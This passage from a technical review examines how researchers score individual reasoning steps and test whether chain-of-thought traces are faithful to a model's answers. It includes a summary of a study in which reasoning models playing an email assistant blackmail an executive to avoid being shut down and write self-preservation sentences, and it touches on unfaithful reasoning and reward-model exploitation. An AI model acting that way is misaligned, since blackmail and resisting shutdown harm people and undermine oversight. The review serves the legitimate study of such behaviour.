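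Over the steps a model might write, advantages average zero, but information gains average zero or less, because a logarithm falls more when a probability drops than it rises when the probability increases by the same amount. In the earlier example, the model wrote an equation a quarter of the time, which raised its chance of success from .45 to .90, and otherwise wrote a clumsy expansion, which lowered it to .30. The advantages average zero, but the information gains average .25 × 1 − .75 × .585, or about −.19 bits. A negative average is therefore not evidence that the reasoning does harm.

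Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) train on this kind of score in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*. Their system has one part that plans each step and another that writes it out. For each prefix, they sample two candidate steps and estimate the probability of success after each. They use the pair for training only if the natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by more than 0.4, so one step must be at least about 1.5 times as likely to lead to success as the other.

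Xiong and colleagues use eight rollouts per prefix, as Math-Shepherd did. If they only counted successes, this filter would let through many pairs that differ only by chance. For example, if two candidates both had a true success rate of .10, nearly half the time one would have no successes in eight rollouts and the other at least one, and the pair would pass. Xiong and colleagues reduce this noise by weighting the rollouts, partly with a trained model that estimates the chance of success. They also point out that training only requires knowing which candidate is better, not the exact probabilities.

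On two of the four benchmarks, the rollouts come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters instead of the model in training, because the small model is faster. In a test, models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters estimated the chance of future success about equally well, which is some evidence against the objection that values do not transfer between models. But on the two hardest benchmarks, the small model did much worse, and the researchers went back to rollouts from the model in training.

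Xiong and colleagues use no separate process reward model. They argue that a model in training can learn to exploit such a scorer's errors, so the scorer needs repeated retraining. Yang and colleagues and Zou and colleagues also measure success directly during training, in 2026 methods for choosing which prefixes get more rollouts. Researchers are therefore still working on rollout-based credit, but these few papers don't show how widely developers use it in their largest models.

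### What a correct-answer score cannot explain

Suppose a model always answers 20 to the earlier problem about the number of bits in 66666 (base 16), because it never considers the leading zero. The correct answer, 19, has a probability of zero throughout, so every step's correct-answer score is zero. These scores don't explain why the model answers 20. Hard and soft labels are also zero for every step, including the true statement that each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits.

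The own-answer score is no more useful here, since the model's probability of answering 20 bits is 1 from the start. The score helps only when the wrong answers vary from one trace to the next. The rule used for phi-4 would exclude this problem because the model never solves it. We therefore learn little from research on training about errors that a model makes consistently.

The correct-answer score also needs an answer key. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. A process reward model can then score steps on new problems without a key by generalising from the problems it learned on. Wang and colleagues tried this on a Hungarian school-leaving exam with 33 questions. The solutions their process reward model chose earned 9 more points out of 100 than those chosen by an outcome reward model. The result is encouraging, but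 the test was small, and the model's step scores are predictions rather than measurements. A predictor can look accurate overall yet fail to identify the best of several next steps, as the value network did in the VinePPO experiments.

When people disagree about the answer, a researcher has to pick one as the target, and the score measures how far each step moved the model towards that choice.

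## What happens to the model's answer when a step is cut, corrupted or unlearned?

Many faithfulness tests need no answer key because they track the model's own answer. The researcher removes or falsifies part of the trace, or alters the model's parameters, and checks whether the answer changes. The own-answer score instead leaves the trace unchanged and compares each step with other steps the model might have written.

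### Four ways to alter a trace

Lanham and colleagues introduced four such tests in 2023, and many later tests follow them. Their model had 175 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Its reasoning traces averaged four sentences, which is very short by present standards.

- Early answering: the researchers cut the trace after each sentence and forced an answer.
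- Added mistakes: a version of the model without assistant training rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake. The original model then wrote the rest of the trace and answered.
- Paraphrasing: a language model that could not see the question reworded the first part of the trace, and the original model continued from there.
- Filler: a row of dots replaced the whole trace.

The researchers used paraphrasing and filler dots to test whether traces help for some reason other than their visible content. In both tests, they measured how often the model gave the correct answer. Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the wording did not carry hidden useful information. Filler dots did not raise accuracy on any task, so the extra computation that a longer text allows does not explain the benefit either.

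For early answering and added mistakes, the researchers compared each answer with the one the model gave after its complete trace. The last two columns of the table show roughly what share of answers differed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Changed by early answering | Changed by added mistakes |
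|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | .44 | .52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | .26 | .31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | .11 | .20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | .12 | .21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | .12 | .23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | .07 | .15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | .05 | .11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | .02 | .07 |

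A trace can strongly affect a model's answer without making it more accurate. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers changed more than on any other task except AQuA. The trace must have moved the model away from correct answers almost as often as towards them. Scores against the model's own answer would reflect these changes, while scores against the correct answer would largely cancel out across the collection.

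Adding mistakes changed more answers than early answering did on every task. A false statement can mislead the model, whereas a missing one only leaves it with less information. Chance may also contribute, because the model wrote a new ending after each mistake, and a new ending sometimes changes the answer even without a mistake.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. They took a high share as a sign of less faithful reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, answers stayed the same more often for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that a model seems to produce faithful traces only if it is capable enough for the task, but not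 too capable.

### Dependence or ability?

The table is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Its rows are ordered from the lowest accuracy without a trace to the highest, and early answering changes fewer answers as that accuracy rises, with only TruthfulQA slightly out of order. If a model already answers 96% of questions correctly without a trace, cutting the trace short is unlikely to change many answers, even if the trace faithfully describes the model's reasoning.

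Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of model sizes on three families of open models. Among the Pythia DPO models, the smallest usually kept their answers, those with about a billion parameters kept them least often, and larger ones kept them more often than those did. In the Llama 2 family, where the smallest model tested had 7 billion parameters, larger models kept their answers more often.

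The smallest models had a different reason for keeping their answers. They tended to choose a particular letter whatever the question was, so a trace made little difference. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the options and asking again without a trace:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without a trace}}{\text{share of answers with the same letter after shuffling}}$$

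Suppose two models both keep their answers on 90% of four-option questions. The first is strongly biased towards A, so it also chooses the same letter 90% of the time after shuffling, and its normalised score is 1. The second answers correctly wherever the correct option appears, so it chooses the same letter only when that option happens to stay in place, about 25% of the time, and its score is 3.6. The two models are equally unfaithful by the original measure, but only the accurate one gets a high normalised score.

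Across models and tasks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original measure and 74% in the normalised one. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure is a valid test of faithfulness.

The 74% figure overstates the evidence because the correction itself contributes to the correlation. A model that knows the answers still picks them when their positions change, which makes the denominator smaller and the score higher. But the criticism does not depend on this figure, since the original experiments' table shows a similar pattern without the correction.

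Lanham and colleagues had already suggested that larger models rely less on their traces because they can predict the answer without them. They saw this as a possible cause of unfaithful reasoning, not a flaw in the measure. They also accepted that a trace can be faithful even if the model had computed its answer beforehand. If a model has already computed that 5 × 4 is 20 and then writes "5 × 4 = 20", the trace describes its reasoning accurately, although cutting that step would not change the answer. These tests therefore measure whether the answer depended on the trace, and low dependence is weak evidence that the trace misdescribes the model's reasoning.

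Own-answer scores can give a different result from early answering. If a model solves an AIME problem in 95% of rollouts but almost never when forced to answer immediately, early answering will change nearly every answer, even though the own-answer scores for a correct trace total only .05.

### Removing a step from the model's parameters

Bentham and colleagues also suggested that larger models may store the content of their traces in their parameters. If so, deleting a sentence removes little information, because the model can supply the missing fact itself. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model rather than the text.

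They first ask the model for an answer without a trace, then for a trace and a second answer. They keep only the questions on which the two answers agree, whether or not the answer is correct. For each sentence of the trace, they take a fresh copy of the model and train it to give that sentence's content words a lower probability. This is called *unlearning*. The altered copy then answers the question again without a trace. If $p(y)$ was the original probability of the first answer and $p_i(y)$ is its probability after unlearning step $i$, the step's score is

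$$p(y)-p_i(y)$$

A positive score means the model became less likely to give its original answer. The researchers also use a yes-or-no measure, under which a trace counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer.

They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model and the questions, 22% to 71% of traces counted as faithful. Adding mistakes to the traces instead changed 16% to 65% of the answers. Unlearning changed more answers than added mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations. To check that unlearning had not simply damaged the models, the researchers measured general knowledge on MMLU, which hardly changed. They also checked the answers to 20 other questions from the same set, and on average at least 94% stayed the same.

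Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit on faithfulness. An answer may stay the same after unlearning because the trace was unfaithful, but also because the unlearning failed or the model has another way to reach the answer.

In a student workshop paper, *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) found that the figures can also be too high. They repeated the experiment with two controls. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another question. In the other, it unlearned the original sentence with its words shuffled.

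| What LLaMA-3 8B unlearned | Questions on which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The original step | 36.3% |
| The same words, shuffled | 24.7% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 22.1% |

In one example, the model had chosen eyeglasses as an object that refracts light. It changed its answer after unlearning the sentence "It could take years or even decades for them to decompose naturally."

Up to three fifths of the original figure may therefore come from side effects of the unlearning. The earlier checks could easily have missed this because they averaged over single unlearned steps, while the yes-or-no measure counts a change after any step. In those checks, unlearning one step changed about 2% to 4% of the 8B model's answers to other questions. If each of six steps had an independent 4% chance of changing an answer, at least one would do so 22% of the time. Consistent with this, Mitsuhashi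 and colleagues found that answers changed more often for longer traces, both in the original test and in the controls.

Subtracting the control results leaves 14.2 percentage points for the 8B model and much less for a 70B model. The researchers suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, but they did not test this. They also warn that subtraction may not remove the side effects cleanly, since unlearning some sentences disturbs the parameters more than unlearning others.

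Even a perfect version of this method would measure only whether the knowledge in a step supports an answer that the model can give without writing the step, which is narrower than what the own-answer score measures. The method uses only questions with matching answers, so it excludes every case in which the reasoning changed the model's answer. It would exclude most hard mathematics problems, because the model needs its trace to solve them.

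### A fall in confidence after a false step

An answer can survive a false step even though the model has become much less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this loss of confidence with Normalized Logit Difference Decay, or NLDD. A *logit* is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The margin $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token. The researchers falsify one step, cut everything after it, and compare the new margin with the margin after the complete, unaltered trace:

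$$\text{NLDD}=100\times\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75. If it rises from 8 to 12, the score is −50, and the model has become more confident of the correct answer. Ye and colleagues also divide both margins by a constant for each model to compare models. This constant cancels out of the formula, so only the division by the clean margin affects the score.

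Ye and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 examples from each of three tasks: GSM8K, bracket matching, and PrOntoQA, which uses logical rules about invented categories. On GSM8K, the average score was 96 or 97 for Llama and DeepSeek and 61 for Gemma. On PrOntoQA, Gemma answered 99% of questions correctly but had an average score of −52. They conclude that the trace interfered with an answer the model had already computed.

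Their most general claim is that models have a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the trace, after which further steps have little or even a negative effect on the answer. They place the horizon at the step with the highest average score, leaving out the first step. Their results by model and task vary more than the claim suggests:

| Task | Steps in the trace | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
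| GSM8K | 8 | step 6 (75%) | step 5 (63%) | step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | step 11 (92%) | step 11 (92%) | step 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | step 16 (100%) | step 16 (100%) | step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps that could have little effect. The paper also reports a score of about 12 for Gemma on matching brackets, a task on which the model's accuracy was 0%. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the researchers used only questions the model answered correctly.

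The method also introduces a false statement and removes everything that followed it, so a score can reflect either change. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a low score for a late step may mean that the model did not rely on that step or that the earlier steps were already enough. A developer could stop the model sooner in either case, but only the first explanation concerns the step itself. A high score for an early step may come from the loss of the later steps rather than from the false statement. Comparing the result with a trace cut at the same point, but without the false statement, would separate the two effects.

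### Which answers, and whose text?

The tests differ in three ways that affect what we can conclude from them. The last row describes an informal 2023 experiment with GPT-4.

| Test | Target answer | Questions kept | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Its answer after the full trace | All | Its own text, cut short |
| Added mistakes | Its answer after the full trace | All | One sentence from another model, then its own text |
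| Paraphrasing | Correct answer | All | Reworded text, then its own |
| Filler | Correct answer | All | Dots it would not normally write |
| Unlearning | Its answer without a trace | Those with the same answer with and without a trace | The question only |
| NLDD | Correct answer | Correctly answered ones | A trace cut after a false step |
| Changed number | Correct answer | Correctly answered ones | Its own text with one number changed, then a new ending |

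When researchers keep only correctly answered questions, the two targets coincide, and the results say nothing about wrong answers.

The GPT-4 experiment shows what this kind of filtering can hide. Researchers took GSM8K problems that the model had solved with a trace, changed a random number in each trace by up to 3, and had the model write a new ending from there. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer 68% of the time, compared with 33% for the older GPT-3.5, in samples of about 100. It also succeeded 65% of the time on problems that it could not solve without a trace, so knowing the answer in advance does not explain the result.

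The model may have detected the wrong number and continued with the right one. Many numbers in a trace are also copied from the question, so the model can look them up again. If the model did correct the error, the test partly measures how well a model repairs errors. Because the filter removed all wrong answers, the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 would return to a wrong answer as reliably as to a correct one. If it did, something other than skill at repairing errors would be the cause.

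The same experiment estimated *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for a later number among the earlier ones by blanking them out in every combination. In the one example trace reported, more capable models drew on a wider range of earlier numbers. If a model takes a number from several places, changing one of them may have little effect.

A false step also differs from the alternatives that an own-answer score considers. Let $a$ be the step the model wrote after prefix $s$, and let $a'$ be the false version. If the model writes its own ending in both cases, the effect of the corruption is $Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$, while the advantage is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. They differ by

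$$\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big]-A(s,a)=V(s)-Q(s,a')$$

In the triangle problem, suppose a model almost always writes "25 + 144 = 169" and then has a .95 chance of reaching 30 cm. The value before this step is also about .95, so the step's advantage is close to zero. Now suppose a researcher changes 169 to 196, which makes the hypotenuse 14 cm and the perimeter 31 cm. If the model accepts the false figure, its chance of reaching 30 cm may fall to .10, an effect of .85. If it notices the error, the chance may stay at .93, an effect of .02.

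The corruption test shows that the model uses this figure when it doesn't correct the error, which the near-zero advantage does not show. A researcher needs the advantage to find out why this trace ended differently from others. The corruption test is more useful for finding out whether the model would follow its written reasoning even where that reasoning is wrong.

### Does faithfulness go with accuracy?

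Bentham and colleagues found that more accurate models had higher unfaithfulness scores after the correction for letter preferences. The relation goes the other way when people label the traces. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analysed 1,303 traces from FaithCoT-Bench that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful. People had marked 45% of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers.

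The researchers compared these labels with a step-removal score. They deleted each step in turn, measured the absolute change in the probability of the trace's own answer, and averaged these changes. The score applies to both correct and wrong answers. The altered traces contain only the model's own sentences, though the model might never have skipped the deleted step. A higher score should mean a more faithful trace.

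| Label | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | .23 | .37 |
| Unfaithful | .41 | .40 |

For correct answers, unfaithful traces scored higher than faithful ones, the reverse of what the score should show. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that wrote its trace to justify an answer may depend more on the exact text. For wrong answers, neither this score nor the other automatic measures based on answer changes, logical support or the structure of the trace did detectably better than chance. Answer correctness alone identified unfaithful traces at least as well as any of these measures.

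People cannot observe how a model reached its answer, so their labels may partly reflect how convincing the trace was. A trace with a wrong answer is more likely to contain something unconvincing. The disagreement between the score and the labels therefore shows that they measure different things, but not that the labels are right.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, use a measure that depends on neither human labels nor changes in the final answer. A language model first reads the trace and decides which earlier steps logically support each later one. The researchers then make two comparisons for each step:

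- $D_1$ is how much the model's predictions for the words of the step differ when it sees all the earlier steps instead of only the supporting ones.
- $D_2$ is how much they differ when it sees the supporting steps instead of only the question.

Both are KL-divergences, summed over the tokens of the step. The unfaithfulness of the step is

$$\frac{D_1}{D_1+D_2}$$

This measure is the share of the model's dependence on earlier text that the visible logic does not account for. Suppose the final answer "30 cm" follows from "5 + 12 + 13 = 30". The measure should be low if that line alone is enough for the model to predict the answer, and higher if the prediction also depends on an unrelated guess near the beginning.

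This measure concerns how a step depends on earlier text, whereas an own-answer score measures the step's effect on the model's answer. The remark about point A in the geometry trace has a high own-answer score, but that score does not show which earlier steps led the model to write it. The new measure uses only the text already in the trace, with no target answer or rollouts. Because it is a ratio, a step that hardly depends on earlier text can still have a high score. With $D_1=.002$ and $D_2=.008$, unfaithfulness is 20%, the same as with $D_1=2$ and $D_2=8$.

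As a check, Liu and colleagues told a model that an expert agreed with its earlier answer and told it not to mention this. For the largest Qwen3 model they tested, the average unfaithfulness of the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and also rose on the other two question sets. The increases are small but in the expected direction.

Across five models, the final answer was more unfaithful when the model was less certain of it, with rank correlations from .33 to .80. There was no clear relation for the trace as a whole. Some of the correlation for the answer may follow from how unfaithfulness is defined, because when a model is almost certain of each token whichever steps it sees, the predictions used to compute $D_1$ can't differ much.

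The unfaithfulness score was weakly related to correctness, and the direction of the relation differed between question sets. For the same Qwen3 model, a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one in about 44% of pairings on both mathematics sets and 63% on a set of questions that require combining several facts. 50% would mean no relation.

Training a model to be more accurate did not make it more faithful by this measure either. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own correct solutions. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 75.7% to 78.2%, while the average unfaithfulness of its traces rose from 17.3% to 19.8%. On Omni-MATH-2, a harder set, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points and unfaithfulness stayed at about 22%.

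## Does a score near zero mean that the model did not use the step?

A model can depend on a step whose own-answer score is zero. The score compares the step with what the model would have written on average at that point, so it is close to zero whenever the alternatives would have led to the same answer about as often. This happens if the model nearly always writes the step, if it would make the same point later, if another step can serve the same purpose, or if the prompt already determines the answer.

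### Steps the model would have written anyway

Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a Boolean expression, a formula whose parts are each true or false. Suppose the expression is "(A and not B) or C", where A and B are true and C is false. The model writes that "not B" is false, then that "A and not B" is false, and then that the whole expression is false. The first step is logically necessary, because a model that wrote "not B is true" would then answer "true". But a strong model gets such problems right from any point in its trace, so the value is about 1 both before and after the step, and the advantage is about zero.

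Du and colleagues consider the zero correct because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the answer. They recommend the score for problems that a model solves only some of the time. On the Boolean problem, every trace succeeds, so there is no difference in outcome to explain.

To find out whether the step was necessary, one can compare it only with the *other* steps the model might have written. This is the *leave-one-out advantage*, the filtered difference from the section on measurement. The formula given there takes two lines to derive. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model writes the step, $Q$ the value after it, and $\bar Q$ the average value after any other step. The value before the step is a weighted average of the two:

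$$V=\pi Q+(1-\pi)\bar Q$$

Subtracting this from $Q$ gives

$$Q-V=(1-\pi)(Q-\bar Q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad A_{\text{leave-one-out}}=\frac{A}{1-\pi}$$

If the model in the Boolean example writes "not B is true" once in a hundred attempts, and always gets the answer wrong when it does, the correct step has an advantage of .01 and a leave-one-out advantage of 1.

The formula also limits how large the ordinary score can be. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the advantage of a step cannot exceed $1-\pi$. If a model writes a step at least 90% of the time, the step's advantage cannot exceed .1, the threshold for a consequential step. Du and colleagues' procedure should therefore not label such a step consequential, however much the answer depends on it.

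For such steps, few rollouts are left to compare. If the model makes the error in one of every hundred rollouts, a sample of 50 will contain no errors about 60% of the time, and collecting 50 rollouts with the error would take about 5,000. If the model never makes the error, a researcher has to write the wrong step into the trace, as in the corruption tests of the previous section.

The result also depends on what counts as the same step. A model rarely writes exactly the same paragraph twice, so if any change in wording makes a step different, $\pi$ is close to zero and the leave-one-out advantage is nearly the same as the ordinary one. "Not B is false" and "B is true, so its negation is false" would then be alternatives to each other, and neither would look necessary. The leave-one-out formula makes a difference only if the steps are grouped by meaning.

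### Content that returns later

A model that leaves out a remark at one point may make it a few sentences later. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the triangle problem and then writes a check that catches it. In rollouts from the prefix before the check, the model writes the check immediately 20% of the time, later 70% of the time, and never 10% of the time. It reaches the correct answer of 30 cm in 95% of the rollouts that contain the check and 45% of those that don't.

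| Compared with | Chance of 30 cm with the check here | Chance of 30 cm in the comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts from the prefix | .95 | .90 | .05 |
| Rollouts with a different next step | .95 | .89 | .06 |
| Rollouts in which the check never appears | .95 | .45 | .50 |

The top row shows the advantage and the middle row shows the leave-one-out advantage. Excluding the check only from the next step hardly changes the result, because the check appears later in most of the remaining rollouts.

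*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares rollouts that contain a step with rollouts in which its content never appears. In the paper's fictional scenario, a language model plays "Alex", an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

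They first measure a sentence's *resilience*, which is the number of times its content comes back:

1. Resample the trace from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, resample from the position of that sentence and search again.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears.

Their second measure, *counterfactual++ importance*, uses only the rollouts in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears from its position onward. It compares their outcomes with those of rollouts that include the sentence. Like *Thought Anchors*, it uses the KL-divergence, so the measure has no target answer and no sign.

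Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models. Their content disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about .001 to .003, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points for an outcome with a probability near one half. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. When the researchers filtered only the next sentence, all sentence types looked about equally important.

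The result for plans is questionable because the filter selects rollouts by what the model wrote later. Suppose a model blackmails Kyle in half of all rollouts, whether or not it states a plan at this point, and always states a plan somewhere before it does so. Rollouts that never contain a plan will then never end in blackmail, so the measured effect will be large even though stating a plan here changed nothing. Similarly, the difference of .50 in the triangle problem is the effect of the check only if the rollouts without it are no worse in other respects. The ordinary advantage avoids this problem because it keeps every rollout.

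The self-preservation result is more secure, but it applies only to the sentences about self-preservation, not to the motive itself. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are rationalisations and do not drive the decision. They also call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Every rollout starts from a prompt that tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to continue pursuing its goals, so the motive could affect the decision whether or not the model states it.

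A test can also give a result near zero because of the text the researcher inserts. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause, to see whether they would deter blackmail. Some were handwritten or taken from other traces. The researchers got the rest by resampling the model from the same prefix until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had effects close to zero, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after about a quarter of the handwritten and borrowed sentences, but after only 11% of the resampled ones. So when a handwritten doubt has no effect, the model may be ignoring a sentence that does not fit, and a doubt it produced itself might still have changed the outcome.

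### When another step is enough

A trace can contain the same result twice. If a model works out that the hypotenuse is 13 cm and later confirms it with a check, changing either line alone may leave the answer the same, because the other line still supplies the number. A test that alters one step at a time would then give both lines a score of zero.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, propose a *True-Thinking Score* that allows for this. The target $y^*$ is the model's own forced answer after its full trace. To score a step, the researchers cut the trace right after it, force an answer, and record the probability that the model gives to $y^*$. They do this four times, with the step either original or altered and the earlier steps either original or altered. Write $p(c,x)$ for the result, where $c$ stands for the earlier steps and $x$ for the step itself, with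 1 for original and 0 for altered. The score has two terms:

$$\text{necessity}=p(1,1)-p(1,0)\qquad\qquad\text{sufficiency}=p(0,1)-p(0,0)$$

$$\text{True-Thinking Score}=\tfrac12\big(|\text{necessity}|+|\text{sufficiency}|\big)$$

The necessity term measures whether altering the step affects the model's answer when the earlier steps are intact. The sufficiency term measures whether the original step can still lead the model to that answer when the earlier steps no longer support it.

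The researchers alter a step by raising or lowering its numbers by 1, 2 or 3. If the step contains no numbers, they delete it. In the earlier steps, they change only the numbers.

The table gives an invented example for the check "5² + 12² = 169 = 13²", showing two models' probabilities of answering 30 cm.

| | Check original | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, earlier steps original | .98 | .97 |
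| Model 1, earlier steps altered | .70 | .10 |
| Model 2, earlier steps original | .98 | .98 |
| Model 2, earlier steps altered | .10 | .10 |

For Model 1, the necessity of the check is .01 and its sufficiency is .60, so its True-Thinking Score is about .31. The check was redundant in the original trace, but the model can use it when the earlier numbers are wrong. Model 2 ignores the check whether or not those numbers are wrong, so the score is zero. If rollouts from just before the check nearly always reach 30 cm, the check's own-answer score is close to zero in both models. The True-Thinking Score can therefore distinguish these models when the own-answer score cannot.

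Zhao and colleagues give a real example from Nemotron3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. The model had to simplify a trigonometric expression. It correctly reached cot x, then repeated the derivation as a check. Altering the numbers in the check changed the probability of cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were also altered.

A sufficiency near zero can mean that the model followed the altered earlier steps to another answer and ignored the correct check. It can also mean that the model kept its original answer because it could work that out from the question without any of the steps. The difference between the two probabilities is near zero in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the probabilities themselves.

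The score also relies on forced answers, which tend to miss the effect of plans. A sentence like the proposal in *Thought Anchors* to convert a number to decimal would probably get a True-Thinking Score near zero. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, as one would expect if forced answers depend mainly on results already in the text.

### How many steps score near zero?

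Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it has minimal effect on the answer, and they count the steps that score .005 or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored this low. Larger models generally had fewer such steps, but Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, had a larger share (about 35%) than the much smaller Nemotron3-Super-120B (nearly 30%). Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

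High scores are rare. In traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems, the average score was about .03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above .3. Consequential steps were also rare in Du and colleagues' data, although the two studies use different measures.

The researchers also tested whether the model needed the low-scoring steps. They removed some of the steps from each trace and had the model answer again from the rest. For Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, accuracy was largely unchanged when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but it fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

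A score near zero is good evidence that the model did not need the removed text to read off its answer, but weaker evidence that it did not need that text to write the solution. The model wrote the later steps with the removed text still in its context. Suppose a model writes a plan, carries it out and gets 13. If we then delete the plan, the 13 is still there, but the model might never have reached it without the plan.

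A training experiment comes closer to testing this. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano on 300 of its own traces after removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from each. The model then had to write its own shorter solutions.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 88% | 88% | 732 | 488 |
| GSM8K | 76% | 87% | 349 | 279 |

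The 2026 revision of the paper claims that this training cuts the length of reasoning by 66%, but its reported token counts show a cut of one third on MATH, from 732 to 488 tokens, and one fifth on GSM8K. The new MATH length is about two thirds of the old one, which may explain the error. The result still suggests that the model could learn to do without a sizable part of its reasoning. But fine-tuning changes the model, so this doesn't establish that the original model could have left out the same steps.

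### Can one make a model use a step?

If low-scoring steps differ from high-scoring ones inside the model, researchers should be able to turn one kind into the other. Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over steps with very high scores, did the same for steps with a score of zero, and took the difference. While the model processed a chosen step, they added this difference to its internal activity or subtracted it, a method called *steering*.

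In one test, the model had answered correctly even though a step contained a wrong number. The researchers steered it towards using that step and counted how often its answer became wrong. In the other test, a wrong number in a step had misled the model, so they steered it away from the step and counted how often its answer became correct. The table compares steering with a random change of the same size. The problems are from MATH, but the steering direction came from a different set. Each figure is for the layer where the method worked best.

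| Model | Right to wrong, steered | Right to wrong, random | Wrong to right, steered | Wrong to right, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 50% | 2% | 69% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14% | 5% | 54% | 48% |
| Nemotron, 1.5B | 60% | 22% | 56% | 45% |

The results for Qwen suggest that whether it uses a step corresponds to something inside the model that can be changed. The effects are much smaller for Llama. A random change also corrects many wrong answers in all three models, so that test is weaker evidence about whether the model had stopped using the step. The other test is also limited, because an answer that becomes wrong may not be the one that the wrong number implies, and the model may have gone wrong in some other way.

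The True-Thinking Score measures how much a step affects the model's own answer. It ignores the direction of the effect, so a step that pushes the model away from its answer scores as high as one that pushes it equally far towards that answer. The steering tests instead track the correct answer and start from questions that the model can get right, so they do not show whether steering would make a model use, or ignore, the steps behind a mistake that the model makes consistently.

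### When the prompt settles the answer

Du and colleagues tested what happens to own-answer scores when the prompt suggests an answer. They took 100 anecdotes from Scruples, a collection of posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 100, a clear majority of the readers who voted had judged the author to be in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, answered each question twice, once with this line added to the prompt: "An expert thinks the author is not in the wrong ..."

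The model agreed with the expert in 37 cases without this cue and in 95 with it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. It fell both where the cue changed the model's answer and where the model already gave the expert's answer without it. In the five cases where the model resisted the cue, the traces with and without the cue looked alike, but five cases are too few to draw a conclusion.

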